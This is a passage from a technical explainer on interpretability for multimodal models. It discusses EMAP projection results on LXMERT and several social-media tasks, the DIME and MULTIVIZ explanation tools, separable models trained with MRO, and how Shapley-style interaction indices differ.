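Hessel and Lee next ran the check on real images, using LXMERT, a 14-layer transformer from 2019 that was then among the best models at answering questions about pictures. They tested it on VQA2 and GQA, two question sets whose makers had balanced them so that answering would require both the question and the picture. The model chose from a fixed list of about 3,100 answers for VQA2 and 1,800 for GQA. Projection cut its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA.

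The additive part of LXMERT was still of some use, since always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4% and 18.1%. It was about as accurate as older models that read only the question, which scored 44.3% and 41.1% on the full test sets. This is plausible, because a question like "Is it raining?" narrows the likely answers to yes and no even without the picture.

### Seven tasks from social media

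The other seven tasks had not been balanced in this way. Three use Instagram posts, with labels for the poster's intent and for two aspects of how caption and image relate. A fourth, T-VIS, is to classify whether a tweet's image shows what the text mentions and whether it adds meaning. Another is to predict which of two Reddit posts became more popular, and the last two are about the sentiment of tweets. The papers introducing several of these datasets had suggested that the interplay of text and image mattered.

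Hessel and Lee trained several models that could use interactions, including polynomial SVMs and versions of LXMERT, and projected the best one for each task. They also trained a linear model for comparison. The last two columns below give the percentage of examples on which the best model's label stayed the same after projection and after retraining with a new seed.

| Task | Linear model | Best interactive model | Its projection | Same label after projection | Same label after new seed |
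|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram intent | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| Instagram semiotic relation | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 95.9% | 99.1% |
| Instagram contextual relation | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| T-VIS | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 | 85.5% | 75.5% |
| Reddit popularity | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 | 96.3% | 87.6% |
| Twitter sentiment 1 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Twitter sentiment 2 | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 96.7% | 97.9% |

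The performance figures are areas under the ROC curve for the Instagram tasks and the first sentiment task, accuracy for Reddit and the second sentiment task, and F1 for T-VIS. (F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

Six of the seven models lost almost nothing when projected. The most instructive case is the second sentiment task, where the polynomial SVM beat the linear model by 4.8 points and the projection kept 4.6 of them. Most of the advantage must therefore have come from what the SVM did with the text and the image separately, although an ordinary comparison would have credited interactions between them. A polynomial kernel can also multiply two text features together, and EMAP preserves those products.

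Projection left at least 95.6% of labels unchanged on each of the six tasks, so the steady accuracy does not hide many label changes that cancel out. On average over those tasks, retraining with a new seed preserved about as many labels as projection did (96%), but the comparison differed by type of model. Four of the models are SVMs, whose training reaches nearly the same solution every time. They kept at least 97.9% of their labels after retraining, and projection changed more of their labels than a new seed did. For the other two models, both versions of LXMERT, a new seed changed more labels than projection.

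T-VIS is the exception on both counts. Removing the interactions by projection changed 14.5% of the predicted labels and lowered F1 by 2.4 points. Retraining with a new seed changed more of the labels, 24.5%, but lowered F1 by only 0.2 points.

Hessel and Lee warn against treating these results as facts about the tasks, since EMAP describes one fixed model on one fixed dataset. They suggest that the losses may be small because the tasks don't need complex reasoning across text and image, because the models had too few examples to learn interactions from, or because the parts that process each modality were too weak to produce features worth combining. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, and better ones might learn interactions that LXMERT did not.

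### A flipped label on a single example

EMAP produces a projected score for every example, so it can show which individual predictions change. Hessel and Lee answer "Yes; but with caveats" to the question of whether this is informative about single instances. If a label flips, the model did enough non-additive computation on that example to change its answer. But Hessel and Lee also write that it is hard to draw conclusions from a model's behaviour on individual cases.

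The flips on T-VIS support this. When either the model or its projection was right, the model was right 55% of the time, not much better than chance. The most common flip was from "the text is represented in the image" to "the text is not represented", for images that added no meaning. The model was right in 255 of these cases and the projection in 165.

One of the 255 was a tweet about a dog with eyebrows. The dog was off-centre in the photograph, and Hessel and Lee suggest that the eyebrows might be hard to find without the caption. Another tweet paired text about composing music with a screenshot of music software. The model correctly labelled the text as not represented, and the projection got it wrong. Hessel and Lee propose that the link was too indirect to see from the text or the image alone. These are reasonable guesses about why a combination might help, but we can't tell from a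 flip which words and which parts of the image the model combined.

A flip is also a poor measure of an interaction's size, because whether the label flips depends on how close the score was to the boundary. In the worked example, an interaction of 0.9 did not change the label of a pair that scored 3.0, but an interaction of 0.02 could flip the label of a pair that scored 0.01.

The interaction also depends on which other examples are in the dataset. Removing the third text and the third image from the worked example leaves the scores −1.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 3.0. The row means are then −0.5 and 1.9, the column means are −0.25 and 1.65, and the grand mean is 0.7. The second example now projects to 1.9 + 1.65 − 0.7 = 2.85, so its interaction drops from 0.9 to 0.15. The first example's interaction changes from −0.5 to 0.15, even though the model and both examples are the same as before. With thousands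 of examples, removing one pair would matter far less, but a test set of memes and a test set of news photographs could still give different interactions for the same post.

A further problem with T-VIS is that retraining LXMERT changed almost a quarter of the predicted labels, so an interaction that decided a tweet's label in one trained copy may not decide it in another.

### When accuracy does not drop

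Projection leaves an additive model unchanged, so if it changes any score, the model is interactive on those texts and images. If accuracy also drops, the interactions were improving the model's predictions. Unchanged accuracy is only weak evidence that the model is additive, because scores can change without crossing a decision boundary.

The combining classifier from the skunk meme is interactive, since it gives 0.9 to the full meme and 0.1 to each of the other three versions. Its closest additive model over those four inputs gives 0.7 to the full meme, 0.3 to the text or image alone, and −0.1 when both are absent. With a threshold of 0.5, both models assign the same four labels, so they have the same accuracy on these inputs.

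Wenderoth and colleagues built synthetic datasets with two modalities and used trained networks to compare the F1 lost under EMAP with their own measure, InterSHAP. InterSHAP masks whole modalities to measure the share of the model's behaviour that comes from joint effects, and it does not use labels.

| What the data contain | F1 before projection | F1 lost | Interaction share (InterSHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
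| The answer in one modality only | 99.5 | 0 | 0.2% |
| The answer only in the combination | 92.4 | 43.5 | 98.0% |
| The whole answer in both modalities | 97.4 | 1.8 | 38.6% |
| No pattern at all | 50.0 | 0.6 | 57.8% |

EMAP and InterSHAP agree on the first two datasets. On random data, removing the interactions lowered F1 by only 0.6 points because the network's predictions were no better than chance to begin with. When both modalities held the whole answer, the network used interactions that it didn't need. In both cases, it would be badly wrong to infer from the small loss of F1 that the network was additive.

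The same gap appears in medical data. For the networks that classified blood-forming cells, projection with EMAP did not lower F1, even though most of the probability in predictions of the rare B-lymphocyte progenitors came from an interaction. Wenderoth and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of those cells, which limits their effect on overall performance. That can't be the whole explanation, because they used macro F1, which gives every class equal weight. Most of the rare cells probably kept their predicted labels after projection. The difference in scale may also have contributed, since InterSHAP was applied to probabilities, whereas EMAP, as Hessel and Lee define it, works on the scores before they are converted to probabilities.

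On intensive-care records, a baseline network that predicted when patients would die had an interaction share of 11.0%, and removing the interactions with EMAP even raised its F1 by 0.8 points. The network's F1 was only 15.5, below the 17.8 that another network reached with just one of the two modalities, so its interactions may well have been noise.

The share of variance in the $N^2$ scores that the projection misses measures how far a model is from being additive. Computing it requires no true labels, because it doesn't measure whether the interactions improve accuracy. The share is zero for an additive model and 34% in the three-by-three example, where accuracy could not change. Hessel and Lee's agreement figures partly address whether a model is additive, but a model and its projection can predict the same labels even when their scores differ greatly.

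### Tests on newer models

*Separating Module Gain From Transport Plan Contribution* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions in video with sound, summarises the 2020 result as the finding that the projection often performs as well as the model. This holds for six of the social-media tasks, but on VQA2 the projection lowered LXMERT's score by 30 points.

Wenderoth and colleagues applied EMAP itself to small networks. EMAP is harder to apply to large models that write free text, because it needs a score for every answer on a fixed list, and a benchmark of 1,000 questions would take a million runs. Several studies from 2026 use tests that need less computation, but these don't isolate interactions the way EMAP does.

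One such test gives the model a random image. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that embeds images and text separately, to recognise emotions in social media posts. The fine-tuned model did no worse with randomly shuffled images than with the right ones. This is a stronger negative result than an unchanged EMAP score, because it means the images added nothing useful, either alone or in combination with the text.

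A drop in performance with random images would be harder to interpret, because an additive model could show one too. If a model adds a score for a patient's records to a score for a photograph of their skin lesion, a random photograph will make its predictions worse even though the model has no interactions. For three of their datasets, Koloiarov and colleagues kept one modality of each test example and drew the other at random 256 times. They treat any advantage of the full model over this baseline as confirming "a genuine cross-modal interaction". EMAP avoids this error because the column mean preserves what each photograph contributes by itself.

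Removing the image has the same weakness, because the resulting drop in performance includes whatever the image contributed without the text. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) covers 20 multimodal language models on six benchmarks. Among models that rely on both inputs, removing the image lowered scores by 7 to 15 percentage points on benchmarks that call for combining the two, and by less than 3.5 points on benchmarks where the text mostly suffices. Models that rely more on language lost less than 5.1 points even on the benchmarks that call for both. This difference between benchmarks resembles the one between VQA2 and the social-media tasks.

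Two other studies suggest that better multimodal predictions do not always require more interaction. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) compares four networks that predict survival for patients with brain tumours. The simplest ranked patients with a concordance of 0.636, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and had an interaction share of 4.8%. A network with cross-attention, a mechanism for relating one modality to the other, reached 0.814 with a share of 3.0%. Four networks are too few to establish a trend between concordance and interaction share.

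*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (Burenko, 2026) compares ensembles of networks that each see one modality with networks of the same total size that join the modalities' features near the end. The ensembles consistently performed better when all the networks were trained from scratch. An ensemble that averages its members' outputs is additive on the scale where it takes the average, so in these experiments the ability to learn interactions helped less than having a better set of single-modality networks.

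## Separating the parts of a single prediction

EMAP splits an example's score into an additive part and an interaction, but it doesn't identify which words or image regions produced either one. Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022) introduced DIME (Disentangled Multimodal Explanations), which identifies them by running LIME on each part separately. Their paper begins with a photograph of a glass table, a glass bottle and a wine glass. Asked what the table is made of, LXMERT correctly answers "glass", but it could have got the answer from the bottle.

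### Four explanations for one answer

DIME takes $N$ examples from the dataset, including the one to explain, and calculates their EMAP projections. The projected score is the unimodal part of the prediction, and the rest of the model's score is the interaction part. LIME then masks words while the image stays fixed, and fits one linear model to the unimodal part and another to the interaction part. Masking image regions while the text stays fixed gives two more linear models, for four explanations in all.

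For the photograph, the unimodal explanation highlights the bottle, the wine glass and the table, since all three are glass. The interaction explanation highlights only the table. Plain LIME highlights the bottle and parts of the table.

LIME fits its coefficients by least squares, so the unimodal and interaction coefficients add up to the plain LIME coefficients if all three fits use the same masked copies and nothing limits the number of features. In an invented example, masking the bottle lowers the score for "glass" by 1 whatever the question, while masking the table lowers it by 1 on average across questions but by 3 for this one. The bottle's plain coefficient of 1 is then entirely unimodal, and the table's plain coefficient of 3 is the sum of a unimodal coefficient of 1 and an interaction coefficient of 2.

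| Image region | Unimodal part | Interaction part | Plain LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Table | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Lyu and colleagues overstate what DIME shows when they say it makes it certain that the model answered "glass" because of the table and not the bottle. In the invented example, the bottle still adds 1 to the score, and if the next-best answer were only 0.5 behind, hiding the bottle could change the answer. The interaction explanation shows what the model does differently for this question than for the average one, so a region can matter to the answer without appearing in that explanation.

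Conversely, if masking the bottle had no effect for this question, its unimodal coefficient would still be 1 and its interaction coefficient would be −1. Someone who looked only at the unimodal explanation would think the bottle had helped.

DIME also doesn't show which words interact with which regions. It lists the interacting words and regions separately, so a question about a red cup and a blue plate could produce the same two lists whether the model connected each colour with the correct object or swapped them.

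### Reusing the table of scores

Calculating the unimodal part takes $N^2$ runs of the model, and LIME needs that part for every masked copy. With 100 examples and 1,000 masked copies, this would take ten million runs for one modality.

Most of these runs would repeat earlier ones, because masking words in one text changes only that text's row in the table of scores. Lyu and colleagues therefore run the model on all $N^2$ pairings once and store the scores. For each masked copy of the text, they run the model on that copy with each of the $N$ images, replace the text's row with the new scores and recalculate the means. This takes 100,000 runs in the example, plus 10,000 for the original table, which all 100 examples can share. For masked images, they replace a column instead.

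With this shortcut, the column mean for the example's own image includes one score from the changed row, so the text's unimodal explanation depends slightly on the image that came with it. This dependence shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

DIME still takes many model runs, and three modalities would require $N^3$ runs for the table. It also needs continuous scores. Lyu and colleagues found that it often failed on a model that returned only an answer, because masking a few features rarely changed the answer. *LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) fits a single linear model to the features of all modalities and groups the coefficients by modality. It used 35 to 67 times fewer model runs than strong multimodal baselines. However, its linear model is additive, so it saves computation by leaving out the interactions that DIME was designed to show.

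### How well DIME separates the parts

Lyu and colleagues first tested DIME on a task with known correct explanations. They drew pairs of random vectors with ten coordinates each, added the sum of all the coordinates to the dot product of the two vectors, and labelled each pair by the sign of the result. The coordinates are the correct unimodal explanation, and the products of matching coordinates are the correct interaction explanation. They trained a small network to 97.3% accuracy and used DIME to explain its predictions for 1,000 pairs.

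DIME's unimodal explanations had a correlation of about 0.98 with the correct ones, and its interaction explanations about 0.95. Plain LIME's explanations had correlations of 0.63 to 0.70 with both sets of correct explanations. This is roughly as expected for a method that adds the two together, because the sum of two unrelated lists with equal spread has a correlation of 0.71 with each. The test shows that DIME can separate the parts when the features are clean and the interaction is a simple product.

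The next test used real models from 2019 and 2021. Lyu and colleagues explained 100 answers by MDETR on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-drawn shapes, and 100 by LXMERT on VQA. They then replaced each question with another about the same image and explained the score for the original answer again. They measured how much the image explanations changed using cosine distance, which is 0 for lists of weights that point in the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones. The unimodal explanations changed by only 0.005 on CLEVR and 0.001 on VQA, while the interaction explanations changed by 0.295 and 0.808.

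The first pair of numbers is weak evidence, because DIME averages the unimodal part over many questions and replacing one question can hardly change the average. The second pair is more informative, because if the models had been additive, there would have been no real interaction part for a new question to change.

Five people with some knowledge of machine learning decided whether the text, the image, the interaction or a mixture had mattered most in each of 52 answers LXMERT gave on VQA. They did this first with plain LIME and then with DIME. Their average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77 out of 5. Their agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

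The annotators' agreement doesn't show that they were right. Nobody knew the correct category for these answers, and five people can agree on a wrong one if they all see the same misleading picture. DIME also shows the unimodal and interaction parts in separate panels, so everyone can easily choose the panel with the strongest highlights. Because the annotators always saw DIME second, some of their added confidence may have come from a second look.

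### MULTIVIZ and its user studies

MULTIVIZ, a toolkit by Liang and colleagues, can link a chosen word to regions of the image. It takes the gradient of the score with respect to the word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word in the model), adds up the entries of that gradient, and takes the gradient of the total with respect to every pixel. In one example, choosing the word "birds" highlights the birds in the photograph. This method needs one run of the model, while DIME can need 10,000.

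Liang and colleagues checked the method on 52 CLEVR phrases that each referred to one object. For MDETR, which answers 99.5% of CLEVR questions correctly, the object with the strongest average gradient was the right one 55.8% of the time, and the right one was among the top two 80.7% of the time. For an older model with 68.5% accuracy, the figures were 21.2% and 32.7%. The older model may have connected words to objects less well, but the test can't show whether errors came from the model or the method. Results on captioned photographs were much closer to chance, with 44% for ViLT and 35% for CLIP, against 34% for random matching.

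Second-order gradients can also miss interactions. Liang and colleagues found that all of these gradients were zero in a network for intensive-care records, and they called its interactions negligible. But a ReLU network can have strong interactions even when its second-order gradients are zero almost everywhere. Wenderoth and colleagues found interactions in a network for a similar task.

MULTIVIZ has four stages. The first shows the importance of features within each modality, and the second shows interactions. The third shows which parts of the input activate each feature in the model's last hidden layer, and which other examples activate it most. The fourth fits a sparse linear model to show how those hidden-layer features combine into a prediction.

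To test whether the stages help, Liang and colleagues asked people to guess a model's predictions. Each group of three saw a different number of stages for 20 examples. This is a better test than agreement alone, because each guess can be compared with the model's output.

| What the group saw | Questions about images | Film genres | Sentiment in videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance within each modality | 55.0% | 50.0% | 71.7% |
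| + interactions | 65.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| + what activates the model's features | 61.7% | 56.7% | 78.3% |
| + similar examples | 71.7% | 61.7% | 100% |
| + prediction weights | 81.7% | 65.0% | 100% |

Adding interactions raised accuracy by 3.7 to 10 points, but with only three people per group, the differences may reflect who was in which group. No group saw the inputs without an explanation, so the study can't show how often people guessed the model's answer by working out the right answer themselves.

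A second study asked people to classify models' errors as failures to perceive one modality, to connect the modalities, or to reason from what the model had perceived. On VQA, their agreement was 0.14 without MULTIVIZ and 0.60 with it. As with DIME, nobody knew the correct categories.

The best evidence for MULTIVIZ is that it helped uncover a bug. Human annotators examined five features that were active when LXMERT made mistakes and found that two of them responded to questions about colour. The model was right on only 5.5% of examples where "blue" was either the correct answer or the model's answer. Liang and colleagues then searched the code and found that a popular version of the image encoder read the red and blue channels in the wrong order. Anyone can check a bug in the code, unlike a category chosen by annotators. But the clue came from features in the last layer, and the model had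 often connected the right words and image regions before getting the colour wrong.

### Training the parts separately

DIME and MULTIVIZ explain models that someone has already trained. Wörtwein, Sheeber and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Additive Fusion*, instead train a model whose parts are separate from the start. For text, video and sound, its prediction is the sum

$$\hat y=\hat y_{\text{uni}}+\hat y_{\text{bi}}+\hat y_{\text{tri}}$$

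Here $\hat y_{\text{uni}}$ is the sum of the outputs of three networks that each receive one modality, $\hat y_{\text{bi}}$ is the sum of the outputs of three networks that each receive two, and $\hat y_{\text{tri}}$ is the output of a network that receives all three.

This architecture can't guarantee a separation by itself. A network that receives text and video can ignore the video and learn an effect of the text alone. Wörtwein and colleagues prevent this with a training method called Multimodal Residual Optimization (MRO). With two modalities, it minimises

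$$L(y,\hat y_{\text{uni}})+L\big(y,\operatorname{sg}(\hat y_{\text{uni}})+\hat y_{\text{bi}}\big)$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and $y$ is the correct answer. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat $\hat y_{\text{uni}}$ as a constant in the second term. The unimodal networks therefore learn to predict the answer as well as they can without help, and the bimodal network learns to correct their errors.

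Suppose the target is the combining classifier's score for the four versions of the skunk meme. If all four are equally common and $L$ is squared error, the unimodal networks learn the closest additive model, which gives the full meme 0.7 instead of 0.9. The bimodal network learns the corrections, 0.2 for the full meme and the empty one and −0.2 for either part alone. If training minimised only the error of the final sum, $\hat y_{\text{uni}}+\hat y_{\text{bi}}$, the bimodal network could learn all four scores and leave the unimodal networks at zero. The predictions would be the same, but the two terms would no longer separate the effects of each modality from their interaction.

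When modalities are correlated, some effects could belong either to single modalities or to a combination of them. MRO credits these effects to the single modalities because Wörtwein and colleagues prefer the simpler account. A small $\hat y_{\text{bi}}$ therefore shows only that the model had little need for interactions on its training data.

To test the separation, they measured how much unimodal effect remained in the interaction networks and how much bimodal effect remained in the trimodal network. MRO reduced this leakage almost to zero on two simple synthetic tasks. On six real datasets of emotion, sentiment and intent, MRO leaked significantly less than the same architecture with ordinary training. The separation did not reduce accuracy: MRO's average score over ten tasks was 0.599, compared with 0.588 for a single network that receives all the modalities.

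### Explaining a finished model or building a separable one

A separable model gives its parts in one run, while DIME has to estimate them from many pairings of inputs that may never occur in the data. The separable model also computes its prediction directly from those parts, so there is no approximation to check.

But a separable model explains only its own predictions. A hospital that has bought a diagnostic system can't learn how that system works by training a different one, even if the two are equally accurate. If each modality and each combination of modalities has its own network, the number of networks also grows quickly, from three with two modalities to seven with three and fifteen with four.

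Each part can still be a black box. MRO shows how much the combination of text and image added to a score, but not which words or regions were responsible. Running LIME on each part could give the same four kinds of explanation as DIME, without a table of pairings. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) addresses the same problem in I²MoE, a model with separate components for different kinds of interaction. I²MoE compresses each modality into one vector before combining the vectors, so it can't show which word interacts with which part of the image. The paper extends I²MoE to individual words and image patches, scores the pairs with an interaction index, and masks the highest-scoring pairs to check that they matter.

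Other recent models also use residuals, but these don't all measure the same thing. *SynCo* (2026) trains on the part of a joint representation that single modalities can't predict linearly, so a nonlinear effect of the text alone could remain in its "interaction". *Learning What Pairs Miss for Higher-Order Multimodal Alignment* (2026) trains a residual to capture what pairs of modalities leave out, and adds it to the scores of eight existing models without retraining them. This improves those models but doesn't show how they worked without it.

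### Should single-modality explanations stop?

Agarwal argues that researchers should stop relying on explanations that treat one modality at a time. They may highlight plausible words and image regions without showing whether the model connected them. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review, supports the claim that better tools are scarce. It found that methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs mostly capture relationships within a modality. The most common explanations used attention weights, and researchers still dispute whether these weights explain a model's behaviour.

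Agarwal proposes three requirements for a multimodal explanation. The first, Granger modality influence, compares the model with its explanation when a neutral reference replaces modality $m$. If the output changes by $\Delta f_m$ and the explanation for that modality changes by $\Delta E_m$, then for some constants $\alpha_m>0$ and $\beta_m\ge 0$,

$$\Delta E_m\ge\alpha_m\,\Delta f_m-\beta_m$$

The inequality catches explanations that understate a modality's role but not those that overstate it, although Agarwal intends it to catch both. If the model ignores an X-ray, $\Delta f_m$ is zero and any heatmap satisfies the condition. Ruling out exaggerated heatmaps would also require an upper limit on $\Delta E_m$.

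The second requirement, synergistic faithfulness, has two tests for each modality. Keeping only the features that the explanation highlights should leave the output almost unchanged, and removing them should change it substantially. Both tests leave the other modalities intact, so they can't detect whether modalities interact. For example, an explanation that highlights all of the skunk meme's text and image passes for both the combining and the adding classifier. Keeping all the features leaves the score unchanged, and removing the text lowers it by 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other. Every explanation of an X-ray that the model ignores also fails the removal test, even a correct one, because removing features from that X-ray can't change the output.

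The third, unified stability, limits how much an explanation may change after a small change to the input. Changing one modality without altering its meaning should barely affect the explanation for that modality, and a tiny change to one modality should barely affect the explanation for another. In Agarwal's example, a slight change to a photograph of a dog left the model's caption the same, but the concept "memes" then scored higher than "puppy".

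Agarwal's case is strongest for models that depend heavily on interactions, such as LXMERT on VQA, and weaker for nearly additive models. An exactly additive model has no interaction between text and image, so explaining each separately leaves none out.

There is evidence that some tasks come close to this. Wörtwein and colleagues asked people to rate the emotion in 100 video clips from the transcript, the silent video or the muffled sound alone, and then from everything together. A weighted sum of the three separate ratings explained 85% of the variation in the combined ratings. Removing the interaction networks from their MRO model lowered its average score only from 0.599 to 0.587. But these results are averages, and a clip whose meaning depends on the combination could be an exception. The model's interactions were only slightly larger for clips where the weighted sum was further from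 people's ratings of how positive the emotion was (a correlation of 0.20), and the correlation for intensity was not significant.

Agarwal also gives the example of a speaker who uses positive words in a sarcastic tone, which leads a model to classify the sentiment as negative. An explanation of the words alone would be misleading, but the model does not necessarily contain an interaction. If the words raise the score by 1 and the tone lowers it by 3, the model is additive, and explanations of both modalities on the same scale describe it correctly. There is an interaction only if the tone changes the effect of the words. Four runs of the model are enough to measure the joint effect for that clip. If it is large, separate explanations of the words and the tone will mislead. If it is close to zero, they may be adequate, unless opposite interactions involving individual words have cancelled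 out.

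## Interaction indices and why they disagree

If a model receives only a speaker's words and tone, four runs are enough to measure their joint effect. If it also receives a video of the speaker's face, the words and tone have two joint effects, one with the face hidden and one with it visible. With twenty features, each pair has 262,144 joint effects, one for each set of other features that might be present. An interaction index is a rule for combining these effects into one number for each pair or larger group of features.

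Write $\Delta_S f(T)$ for the joint effect of the group $S$ when the coalition $T$ is also present:

$$\Delta_S f(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}f(T\cup L)$$

For a pair this is $f(T\cup\{i,j\})-f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T\cup\{j\})+f(T)$, and for a single feature it is the change in the score when that feature arrives.

Suppose a sarcasm detector gives a clip a score of 1 if words, tone and face are all present and 0 otherwise. The joint effect of words and tone is then 0 when the face is missing and 1 when it is present. The four indices below all average these two values, but they don't all use the same weights.

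### Four indices

The Shapley interaction index extends the random orders behind the Shapley value. Glue the members of the group together, shuffle the glued group among the other features, and measure its joint effect at the point where it arrives. Averaging over all orders gives

$$I_{\text{Sh}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S f(T)$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. In the sarcasm example, words and tone arrive after the face in half of the orders, so their interaction is 1/2.

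The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight:

$$I_{\text{B}}(S)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-|S|}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\Delta_S f(T)$$

With only two contexts, this is also 1/2.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, require the user to choose a largest group size $k$, the order of the explanation. A group smaller than $k$ gets its joint effect with everything else hidden, $\Delta_S f(\varnothing)$. For a group of size $k$, shuffle all the features separately and measure the joint effect in the presence of those that come before every member of the group:

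$$I_{\text{ST}}(S)=\frac{k}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{\Delta_S f(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\qquad(|S|=k)$$

The face comes before both words and tone in a third of the orderings, so the pair of words and tone gets 1/3 at order 2. Each single feature gets 0 because none raises the score alone.

Faith-Shap, from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, also has a chosen order $\ell$. It extends the regression that Lundberg and Lee used for Shapley values by adding terms for groups. The index consists of the numbers $E_T$ that minimise

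$$\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Big(f(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\,|T|\le\ell}E_T\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

while matching the scores of the full and empty inputs exactly.

This is easy to solve for the sarcasm detector, since the six partly masked inputs have equal weights. Let each single feature get $x$ and each pair $y$. Matching the score of the full input requires $3x+3y=1$. The explanation predicts $x$ for an input with one feature and $2x+y=x+1/3$ for an input with two. The true scores for these inputs are all 0, so the squared error is smallest at $x=-1/6$, which makes $y=1/2$.

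| Index at order 2 | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 9/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The three pair terms of 1/2 add up to more than the full score of 1, and the negative terms, such as the face's −1/6, correct for this. The −1/6 does not mean that showing the face lowers the score, which never happens in this example. Faith-Shap is off by 1/6 on each of the six partial inputs. Shapley-Taylor is exact for inputs with one feature but off by 1/3 for inputs with two, and its total squared error is twice as large.

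### Why the Shapley conditions allow more than one answer

For single features, the four conditions listed by Štrumbelj and Kononenko leave only the Shapley value. The proof starts from the fact that any game is a sum of simple games, one for each group of features. A simple game's value is the group's separate contribution if every member is present and zero otherwise. Because attributions must add up across games, it is enough to find them for each simple game. If the group has three features and its contribution is 1, all other features get zero and the three get equal shares that sum to 1, so each gets 1/3.

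If pairs also receive numbers, the same conditions require only that $3x+3y=1$, where $x$ is the number for each feature and $y$ is the number for each pair. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give two of infinitely many solutions. Even for two features that matter only together, the conditions require only that $2x+y=1$. This allows 1/2 for each feature and 0 for the pair, which assigns nothing to the interaction even though neither feature has any effect alone.

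Each index therefore needs an extra condition. All four satisfy the rules on adding games, on interchangeable features and on features that never matter, but only Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap satisfy the rule that the values add up to the total change in the score.

Grabisch and Roubens, who introduced the general Shapley interaction index in 1999, required the interaction of two features to equal the difference that one feature's presence makes to the other's Shapley value. In the two-feature game between words and face, the words have a Shapley value of 1/2 if the tone is always present and 0 if it is always absent, so the interaction between words and tone is 1/2. But the Shapley values of single features already add up to the total change, so adding the interactions makes the sum too large.

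The Banzhaf interaction index follows the same rule but starts from the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect over all contexts equally. Even for single features, Banzhaf values need not add up to the total, which *Dimensions of Power* (2026) attributes to the fixed weight on every coalition. In the sarcasm example, the three values are 1/4 each. However, the Banzhaf value of two merged features equals the sum of their separate values. If we treat words and tone as one feature, its Banzhaf value is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the separate Shapley values of words and tone add up to 2/3. The Banzhaf value's consistency under merging is an advantage when there is no obvious way to divide an input into features.

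Under Shapley-Taylor's extra condition, an interaction of a large group does not count towards its smaller subgroups, except those of the chosen order, so the single features get 0 and the pairs share the whole effect. Faith-Shap instead requires the numbers to be the best fit in a weighted regression. Tsai and colleagues prove that only one weighting satisfies all four original conditions.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) repairs the Shapley interaction index with n-Shapley values, which at order 2 subtract half of a feature's pair interactions from its Shapley value. For the sarcasm detector this gives 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, the same value as Faith-Shap, although the two can differ when there are more features.

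### How much of the rest is present

The indices are easier to compare if we imagine that each of the other features is present with probability $p$. In the sarcasm example, the expected joint effect of words and tone is $p$. If the detector also needed a fourth feature, the expected effect would be $p^2$. The indices differ in how they average this effect over $p$. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves that the Shapley interaction index weights all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 equally. The Banzhaf index uses only $p=1/2$, while weighted versions, which researchers have applied to CLIP, use other values. The papers on Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap derive the other two weightings in the table.

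| Index | Weight on $p$ for a pair | Pair value if four features are needed | Pair value in the eleven-person task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1 everywhere | 1/3 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | only $p=1/2$ | 1/4 | −0.113 |
| Shapley-Taylor | $2(1-p)$, mostly low $p$ | 1/6 | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | $6p(1-p)$, mostly middling $p$ | 3/10 | −0.091 |

The last column comes from an example by Tsai and colleagues in which the indices differ even in sign. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. The joint effect of two people is 1.9 when nobody else is present, because together they make the work possible. It is −1.1 when one other person is present and −0.1 when two or more are. The case with nobody else present gets 18% of the weight under Shapley-Taylor, 10% under the Shapley interaction index, 4.5%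 under Faith-Shap and 0.2% under Banzhaf. As a result, the interaction between the same two people is positive under Shapley-Taylor, zero under the Shapley interaction index, and negative under Faith-Shap and Banzhaf.

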